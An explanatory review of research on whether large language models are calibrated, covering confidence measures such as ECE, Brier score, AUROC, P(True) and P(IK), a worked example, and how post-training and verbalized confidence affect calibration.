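# Do large language models know what they know? The calibration debate

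## What calibration is and how a model's confidence is measured

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time by computing a probability for every token that could come next. Calibration is how closely the confidence a model gives to its answers matches the share of those answers that are right. If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether language models are calibrated, whether the training that turns them into assistants destroys their calibration, and whether a percentage that a model writes beside its answer has any connection to what it knows.

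A fluent wrong answer looks like a fluent right one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them gives low confidence to its errors. Without that signal, people judge answers poorly. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants questions with three models' answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants guessed too high, and longer explanations raised their trust even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

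DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, consider a model that can either act on its own prediction or pass the decision to a human. To minimize cost, the model should act only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − (cost of a human check ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs five times as much as a check, the threshold is 80%. This rule assumes that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. But across eight models and a range of tasks such as loan approval, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. The gap between confidence and accuracy can be very large. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models review finished attempts at 100 programming tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had solved 22% of the tasks, but it estimated its chance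 of success at 77% on average.

Developers seldom publish figures that would let a user correct for this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### The definition and three scores

Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

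Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so nobody can check it on a single one. It also depends on the set of questions. In the escalation experiments, GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% against a true 78%, but this was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its estimate was 38 points too low under one loan-approval condition and 27 points too high under one condition in spotting toxic comments.

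The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|.

A perfectly calibrated model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for the same groups of answers. A calibrated model follows the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into equal intervals, whereas *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) puts equal numbers of answers in each group. ECE depends on how answers are grouped, so values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

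The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is again better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability.

Neither of these measures isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the specific confidence values. Researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the win rate of a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half a win. A coin flip would score 0.5, and perfect separation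 scores 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right.

The second group's accuracy matches its 60% confidence. The first group's accuracy is 75%, 15 points below its 90% confidence, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. For the Brier score, each answer at 90% adds 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and each answer at 60% adds 0.16 if right and 0.36 if wrong. The total is 22.2, or 0.222 per answer. For AUROC, 69 right answers and 31 wrong ones make 2,139 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs and the same confidence in 1,059. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (720 + 529.5) ÷ 2,139, or about 0.58.

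Two other methods could assign confidence levels to the same 100 answers. The first gives every answer 69%, the overall accuracy. The second keeps the original groups but changes the 90% label to 75%.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 69% every time | 0 | 0.214 | 0.5 |
| 75% and 60% | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

A constant confidence of 69% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the 31 wrong answers. It still gets a better (lower) Brier score than the original model. The Brier score can be split into parts, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes. An accuracy of 69% sets a baseline of 0.214. The original model's miscalibration adds 0.0135, and its slight ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones subtracts 0.0054. Neither adjustment applies to the constant, so its score stays at the baseline. Relabelling removes the increase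 from miscalibration but keeps the reduction from discrimination.

Both properties save money under the escalation rule. Suppose a human check costs 1 and an error costs 3, so the threshold is 67%. The original model acts on 60 answers, makes 15 errors and passes on the other 40 questions, for a total cost of 85. With the constant 69%, it acts on every answer, and its 31 errors cost 93. If an error costs 5 instead, the threshold rises to 80% and overconfidence starts to add to the cost. The original model still acts on its "90%" answers, for a total cost of 115, while the relabelled model passes every question to a human, for a cost of 100.

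Good calibration does not show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and rescaling its confidence adds no knowledge. Kaddour and colleagues report that when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex reviewed finished attempts at the programming tasks, its ECE was 0.42. Platt scaling, a correction with two fitted numbers, lowered this to 0.01. But the AUROC was 0.58 before the correction, with a confidence interval that included chance, and Platt scaling cannot raise it because it keeps the answers in the same order. A paper that reports only a low ECE therefore leaves out most of what a user would want to know.

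### Getting a confidence out of a model

All three scores require a confidence value for each answer. There are several ways to get that value, and they can give different results for the same answer. The question "Who was the first president of the United States?" can serve as an example.

The answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to its answer. If the question has lettered options and George Washington is option (B), this is the probability of the token "B". If the answer is free text, one can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. Long answers then get low probabilities even when each token is nearly certain. For example, ten tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.60. The alternative is to sample answers to the same question many times and count how often each one appears. If "George Washington" appears in 17 of 20 samples, the estimate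 is 0.85. The count directly measures output consistency, or how concentrated the answers are, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

Measuring P(True) takes a second step, in which one shows the model the question with a proposed answer, such as "George Washington", asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the probability on "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced this measure in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, together with P(IK), short for "probability that I know". For P(IK), they trained an added output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. To make the training data, they sampled 30 of the model's answers to each question, and a question with 20 right answers became 20 examples of knowing and 10 of not knowing.

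Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, is the simplest to collect. A researcher asks the model how sure it is, and it writes "George Washington, 95%" or "high confidence". This works on any model that produces text, including commercial ones that do not expose their probabilities, and it is the only one of these measures that an ordinary user sees. The result also depends on when the researcher asks, because, as *CALIBER* (2026) explains, a number written before the model reasons through a problem is based on different information from one written afterwards.

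### Strings and claims

The answer probability can understate a model's confidence in a claim, because the model spreads its probability over strings of text and many strings can express the same claim. This defect explains much of the later interest in the other measures. Suppose that for the question above a model puts 0.45 on "Washington", 0.40 on "George Washington" and 0.15 on "John Adams". No string gets half the probability, but the two that name Washington total 0.85. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*, describing how "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability although they mean the same thing in context.

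The choice of wording can change the probability drastically. In an example from *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), a man called Addison has practised for months for his driving test, and the right description of him is "devoted". The model assigned that word a probability of 0.04, but assigned 0.94 to the paraphrase "dedicated". Someone reading only the first number would have concluded that the model did not know the answer. Lin and colleagues make the general point that these probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of expressing a claim, while a person who calls a vaccine likely to work is talking about the vaccine itself.

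This problem has partial remedies. Lettered options remove it, because each answer is then a single token, but they also show the model a list that contains the right answer. Jiang and colleagues added up the probabilities of several paraphrases, which is feasible for short answers but not for long ones. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers, had another language model group them by meaning, and took the share of samples in the largest group as the confidence. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" then all count as one answer. P(True) and stated confidence avoid the problem by asking about the claim, but this adds a further question that the model may answer badly.

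### Base models, post-training and temperature

Which measure works best may depend on how far a model's training has gone. Developers first train a network only to predict text, which produces a base model. This training scores the model on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it directly pushes the probabilities to be accurate. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. RLHF rewards whole answers and does not require the probabilities behind them to match how often the answers are right.

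Temperature scaling is the standard fix for probabilities that are too extreme. A model computes a raw score z for each option and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z). Temperature scaling divides every score by the same number, T, before this conversion. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. A T below 1 makes them more extreme. Researchers choose the T that makes the right answers most probable overall on a set of questions with known answers. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

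Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the options within a question, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is the only linear adjustment of the scores that preserves this ranking. With two options, it also preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, and hence AUROC. With three or more, that ranking can change, because the top option's adjusted probability depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the others. Even then, the method uses no new information about any particular question. If temperature scaling can repair a model's calibration, the model's confidence was on the wrong scale, which is a much milder fault than confidence unrelated to whether its answers are correct.

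In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, on multiple-choice questions. They found expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.22 and 0.25 and concluded that the models were poorly calibrated. A larger T5 had a somewhat lower ECE than a smaller one, 0.21 versus 0.23, but this did not show how well calibrated much larger models would be.

Three disputes followed. The first is whether large models know what they know, or do so only in favourable formats and on familiar subjects. Kadavath and colleagues largely concluded in 2022 that they do know, and Lin and colleagues' work on teaching GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words suggested the same. The second is whether post-training ruins calibration, as OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 seemed to show, or shifts it from the model's probabilities to its stated confidence, as Tian and colleagues proposed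 the same year. The third is whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it knows about the question, or would be much the same whatever it knew.

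## The case that models mostly know what they know

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic made the fullest case that large models know what they know. They tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They argue that the models' probabilities are calibrated on multiple-choice questions, that the models can judge their own answers, and that with some training the models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly before they try. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the last.

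### Choosing from a list

The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. This held for BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of tests; MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects; and LogiQA, a set of logic problems that are difficult for language models. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and five worked examples in the prompt improved it further. The poor calibration that Jiang and colleagues measured in 2020 was therefore not a fixed trait of language models.

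Calibration depended heavily on the format of the questions. It was worse when the models had to write out an option in full instead of giving its letter. Replacing the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above" caused a bigger problem. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the 52B model picked the new option too rarely. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help.

To choose from a list, a model only needs to rank the options. Asked who was the first US president, it can rank George Washington above Barack Obama and Michael Jackson without being sure that Washington is right. If "none of the above" is an option, the model must also judge whether each of the other options is true. Open questions require the same judgment, because the user gets a single answer with no others to compare it to.

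### Judging its own answers

P(True) is a way to ask a model for this judgment directly. In their first test, Kadavath and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect option from each BIG Bench question and asked the models whether each was true. The 52B model was well calibrated here except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. The researchers then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions (TriviaQA), passages with a missing word (LAMBADA), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks.

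In the basic version, the model sees only the answer it is judging. In a second version, it also sees other answers it sampled for the same question. If the question is who was the third US president, the model might see five sampled answers (James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams and George Washington) and then judge whether "James Monroe" is right.

With six generic examples in the prompt, which the researchers counted as zero-shot, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. With 20 examples from the task itself, calibration was reasonably good. The task examples improved AUROC much less, so P(True) could already separate right answers from wrong ones, and the examples mainly corrected its scale. The comparison samples improved results on all the short-answer tasks but helped less with code and worked maths solutions. The 52B model's answers with a P(True) above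 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size.

More recent models show a similar split between discrimination and calibration. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) asked two assistant models a plain yes-or-no question about whether their MMLU answers were correct. AUROC was 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, but ECE was about 0.2 for both. Post-training may have contributed to the poor calibration.

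Models find it harder to judge their own answers than those of other models. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could more easily sort right from wrong among answers written by smaller models. One likely reason is that the wrong answers a model samples tend to be ones it rates as plausible. The base models also had no way to tell whether they had written the text they were judging. The chat format marks who wrote each message, but this seems to make chat models' judgments worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that chat models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from a user. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it appeared as the model's own.

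### Predicting success before answering

P(IK) is the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, made without a proposed answer to judge. Kadavath and colleagues added an output for this estimate and trained it, along with the rest of the model, on trivia questions with 30 sampled answers each. They had also tried having the model write the estimate as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gain.

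On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows how well the 52B model's predictions transferred to other tasks after training on trivia alone and after training on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python programming. Neither training set included GSM8K.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
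| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 |

Training on trivia questions generalized well to arithmetic but gave results not far above chance on GSM8K and LAMBADA. On LAMBADA, P(IK) was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. Training on a wider range of tasks fixed most of this. It also improved predictions on GSM8K without using any GSM8K questions, so at least part of what the model learned was not specific to one task.

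P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", it was 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. On GSM8K problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than hints that led to a wrong answer, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it.

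These results show that P(IK) depends on more than the wording of a question, but they do not show that it draws on self-knowledge. Anyone who saw the article beside the question would also raise their estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly.

### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Ordinary users never see an added output, so Lin and colleagues trained a model to write down its confidence. They fine-tuned OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on arithmetic. Its strengths and weaknesses there differ so much from people's that copying human expressions of doubt would not make it calibrated.

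Each training example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence such as "61%". The researchers set the confidence by measuring how often GPT-3 was right on 100 questions of the same type. This label is crude, since, as they point out, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence just because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong.

The training questions mainly involved addition and subtraction. One test set, Multi-answer, had questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 65% on this set, compared with 21% on the training questions, so a model that repeated its training confidences would have greatly underestimated its accuracy. The other set, Multiply-divide, was harder than the training questions. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE), which is the Brier score multiplied by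 100.

| Source of confidence | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage, after fine-tuning | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Answer probability, no fine-tuning | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| One constant, chosen on the training set | 34.1 | 15.3 |

GPT-3 had learned something that transferred to other tasks, but not reliably. Stated confidence was clearly the best measure on Multi-answer, but on Multiply-divide it did worse than answer probability and no better than the constant. Results also depended on the training set. When GPT-3 was trained on Multiply-divide instead, the error on Multi-answer was 36.3 for stated percentages, hardly better than the 37.4 for answer probability, though a version with five confidence words had an error of 30.5.

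Lin and colleagues conceded that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, without having the same beliefs, but they considered this unlikely if the calibration extended to diverse questions. To check whether simple signs of difficulty could explain the results, they trained a small statistical model on only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. Its errors were 29.7 on Multi-answer and 17.7 on Multiply-divide, both higher than the errors of GPT-3's stated percentages. GPT-3 did almost as well with 50 examples in its prompt as with fine-tuning, which suggests that it had relevant information before fine-tuning.

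Those checks rule out the simplest cues. But the labels were GPT-3's success rates on each type of question, so a model could learn them perfectly without being able to distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a type.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty?

The same doubt applies to P(IK). Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a predictor that recognizes them will score well without any information about the model whose answers it predicts. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this and tested it with two 12B models that had the same architecture but different training text. The models often got the same trivia questions right and wrong, so the researchers looked at those that only one model got right. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, the two models' average P(IK) would rise and fall together on these questions.

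| Trivia questions | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A answered correctly | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B answered correctly | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions that it could answer, so P(IK) contains some information about the particular model. The differences are small, though, at 5 to 7 percentage points on questions that only one model answered correctly. A second test, which also trained each model to predict the other's success, gave a mixed result. B predicted its own success better than A predicted B's, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two predicted A's success equally well, at 0.863.

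*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) later tested how accurate such predictions can be when based on the question alone. The study used a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much knowledge, to predict from only the question whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The encoder's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. Predictors that read Llama's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing the question) scored 0.06 to 0.15 higher on the four datasets where both were compared.

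Part of the encoder's success came from shortcuts, such as recognizing yes-or-no questions, which are easier to get right by luck. When Seo and colleagues removed these questions from one dataset, AUROC fell from about 0.7 to 0.55 for the encoder and from 0.81 to 0.73 for the predictor using Llama's hidden states. The remaining gap looks like self-knowledge, but it may also exist because an 8-billion-parameter model understands the questions better than a tiny encoder. A fairer comparison would replace the encoder with another large model.

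Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict whether Llama would answer MMLU questions correctly, given only the question. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. They concluded that models have little or no special information about their own correctness. However, accuracy is a crude measure here, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would have done about as well as either model.

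Such comparisons can also hide self-knowledge when the models tend to get the same questions right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. With so much agreement, information that predicts one model's success predicts the other's nearly as well. On the full test sets, predictors of a model's correctness mostly did no better with its own hidden states than with another model's.

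Like Kadavath and colleagues, Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where the models differed. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was modest, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside predictor and a perfect score. On maths questions there was no advantage.

A plausible explanation is that each model has memorized a somewhat different set of facts, whereas the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which any model can examine. If so, the arithmetic that Lin and colleagues chose was a poor test of self-knowledge. Question difficulty thus explains most of the success of these predictors, but not all of it on factual questions.

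### What the trained predictions follow

A model could also have information about itself that has little to do with whether it is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers held out some topics for testing. They defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model assigned to the right option.

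Before training, the percentages that the models wrote had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the confidence scores now came from a trained probe, an added output much like the one for P(IK). The rise therefore combines the effect of training with the effect of no longer asking for a number in words, and the experiment does not separate them.

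The researchers then checked whether the trained predictions followed accuracy or output consistency. They calculated consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if a single option has all the probability. Suppose a model puts 97% on a wrong option and 1% on each of three others, one of which is right. Its consistency is 0.88, and its accuracy is 0.01.

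On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, their correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics left out of the training, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely when the researchers tested them on other subjects. As a result, the predictions on unfamiliar topics were much too high for many questions where a model reliably chose the same wrong option.

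Yax and colleagues compare the first kind of prediction to third-person knowledge, because the model learns its track record on familiar topics, as an outside observer could. The second kind resembles first-person knowledge, because it reflects how concentrated the model's own probabilities are. This helps explain why self-knowledge is so hard to isolate. Another model could also learn the track record, which is the more accurate signal. Concentrated probabilities, the signal that transfers, can accompany a firm false belief as well as a firm true one. Consistency is still a useful guide, since a competent model is usually consistent because it is right.

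Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) also found limits to consistency in a small test, reported in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They asked two models from different families 100 trivia questions and sampled three further answers to each. In four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, all three samples supported the wrong answer. But the models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement among the samples did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. This is some evidence that models can detect errors that consistency misses, though it rests on only 17 errors, and three samples give only a coarse measure of consistency.

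Yax and colleagues tested only small models, compressed to save memory, that answered without written reasoning, so larger models might learn something better than consistency. Kadavath and colleagues did not distinguish between what is true and what people say, and a model that has learned a common misconception may be confident and wrong for the same reason people are. They also worked almost entirely with base models, and expected models with further training, such as RLHF, to be less well calibrated.

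## Whether post-training ruins calibration or moves it into words

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes reliability diagrams for the same multiple-choice questions before and after post-training. The points lie close to the diagonal in the first diagram and much further from it in the second. Post-training "hurts calibration significantly", according to the caption.

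The diagrams cover only a subset of MMLU questions, and confidence in them is the probability that GPT-4 put on each of the letters A, B, C and D. Every question therefore contributed four values, including those for options the model did not favour. OpenAI did not ask GPT-4 to state how sure it was. It also treated post-training as a single step. It disclosed that it had used RLHF but gave no details of the method, so the diagrams cannot show which part of the process harmed calibration.

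The post-trained model was less well calibrated than the base model, but its answers were no worse. The two models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and the post-trained model did much better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

### What an answer's probability means after post-training

One reading is that post-training damages a useful estimate. A base model's probability for "A" is also an estimate of the chance that A is right, and a developer could use it to decide which questions to pass to a human. After post-training, that probability overstates the chance that A is right.

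After post-training, however, the probability a model gives an answer may no longer measure how likely it thinks the answer is to be right. Suppose an assistant's best estimate is that A is 80% likely to be right and B 20%. It should answer A every time. If it answered A in 80% of conversations and B in the rest, it would be right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the probability of saying "A" towards 100%, while the chance that A is right stays at 80%. A reliability diagram would show 20 points of overconfidence, even if the assistant had lost no information about its own uncertainty.

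This argument shows that poorly calibrated letter probabilities do not prove a loss of knowledge, but it does not show that the knowledge survived. If training had pushed every favoured answer to exactly 100%, nobody could tell a good guess from a certainty by looking at the probabilities. To show that the knowledge survived, someone would have to recover the 80%, either by rescaling the probabilities or by asking the assistant for it.

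### Rescaling the probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues had already tried rescaling in 2022, in a quick experiment on an assistant they had trained with RLHF from their own base models. The assistant's probabilities looked very poorly calibrated on three sets of questions, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed this on all three.

If RLHF had multiplied the base model's raw scores by 2.5, an 80% probability on one of two options would have become 97%, and a temperature of 2.5 would bring it back to 80%. The same temperature worked for three different sets of questions, so most of the distortion must have been a fairly uniform sharpening that preserved the information about degrees of confidence.

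This is good evidence for the milder reading, but only for that assistant. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. OpenAI did not report a similar test for GPT-4.

### Why base models start out calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why base models are calibrated, which also suggests what might remove that calibration. Suppose that when a base model gives an answer a 70% probability, counting all phrasings of it together, the answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of all those phrasings would then reduce the model's error in predicting text, which training minimizes. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its error.

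The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. It assumes that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This kind of adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its possible answers before it generates the first word. It does not have to predict whether an answer will be right.

The experiments fit this account. They covered more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. Base models were well calibrated in nearly every case where they answered in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion parameters, whereas Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration on lettered options improved with size. Post-trained models were often overconfident. Since the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, this result shows that post-training can harm calibration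 outside multiple-choice tests too.

Their most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the text of example conversations. The third had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The harm therefore seems to come from training on preferences rather than from turning a model into an assistant. However, this is only one small model, and DPO differs from the RLHF that OpenAI used.

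Step-by-step reasoning also disturbs these probabilities, making base models underconfident on maths problems. On school maths, the most common answer among the samples was almost always right, but it made up only a weak plurality of them. This also fits the explanation, because a model usually cannot predict which answer a long chain of reasoning will reach. In a further test on school maths, base models that could more easily learn to predict the distribution of their own answers were also better calibrated.

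### Asking for the number

If an assistant's output probabilities no longer express its uncertainty, a user can ask it to state its confidence as a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Just Ask for Calibration* on five assistants, including GPT-4, without training any of them. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA.

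The basic prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. Another asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. They took this idea from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. Other versions asked for the probability in a separate message, had the assistant explain its reasoning first, or replaced numbers with phrases from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". Numbers worked about as well as phrases, or better, and explaining the reasoning first did not help.

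For comparison, the researchers estimated answer probabilities from ten samples per question, since many of these assistants did not expose them.

To check how well confidence ranked the answers, they used a measure they call AUC. Suppose a user accepts only the answers with the highest confidence. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers the user accepts, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. AUC is the average selective accuracy across all levels of coverage. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the model's overall accuracy. For a model that is right 60% of the time, AUC ranges from about 0.60 with uninformative confidence to about 0.91 with a perfect ranking. A prompt that changes the answers can therefore change AUC even if confidence ranks them no better.

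The table compares the ten-sample estimate with the prompt that asked for four guesses.

| Assistant and questions | ECE, ten samples | ECE, four guesses | AUC, ten samples | AUC, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.915 | 0.814 |
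| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.198 | 0.462 | 0.619 |

On SciQ, asking for four guesses cut ECE by about three quarters for all three assistants shown, but AUC barely moved for the two OpenAI models and fell for Claude 2. For Claude 1 on trivia, asking left ECE unchanged and made AUC much worse. The stated numbers were mostly closer to the assistants' accuracy, but not generally better for identifying wrong answers.

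Results from the different prompts support the same conclusion. When GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a single guess on SciQ, its ECE was 0.234, barely better than with sampling. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered this to 0.084, about as much as asking for four guesses did. AUC stayed between 0.744 and 0.766 whether the prompt asked for one, two or four guesses, so most of the gain came from a change in the scale of the confidence numbers.

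TruthfulQA is an exception. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.462 to 0.619, and Claude 2's from 0.319 to 0.473. GPT-4 also chose much less confident phrases for these questions than for trivia or science. An assistant can repeat a misconception in all ten samples and still state low confidence in it when asked, so stated confidence may contain information that sampling misses. Better answers could also explain part of the rise.

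Ten samples are also a weak baseline. If all ten agree, the estimate is 100%, and no temperature can lower it. This may be why temperature scaling reduced the sampling ECE for GPT-3.5 Turbo on SciQ only to 0.180. Doubling the number of samples did not meaningfully improve that model's calibration. For the Claude models, the default settings also excluded the least likely tokens, which makes samples agree more often than the model's full probabilities imply. Tian and colleagues showed that stated confidence was often better calibrated than a rough estimate of the output probabilities, which is a weaker result than showing it was better calibrated than the probabilities themselves.

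They also did not show that post-training had moved calibration from the probabilities into words. They collected stated confidence only from finished assistants, so they could not compare a model's stated confidence before and after post-training. They did compare the output probabilities of Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF, and found that both ECE and AUC generally got worse. The worse AUC suggests that the probabilities separated correct answers from incorrect ones less well after RLHF, which rescaling would not fix.

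### Asking newer models

More recent assistants still state higher confidence when they are more likely to be right, but their stated confidence does not vary enough. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to its main analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

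That gap of 9 points depends on the choice of questions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school admission test, where their accuracy was 58.6%. They were mostly underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, which were easier for them. Psychologists have long observed this hard-easy effect in people. It arises whenever confidence varies less with difficulty than accuracy does, so a test with more hard questions will make the same model look more overconfident.

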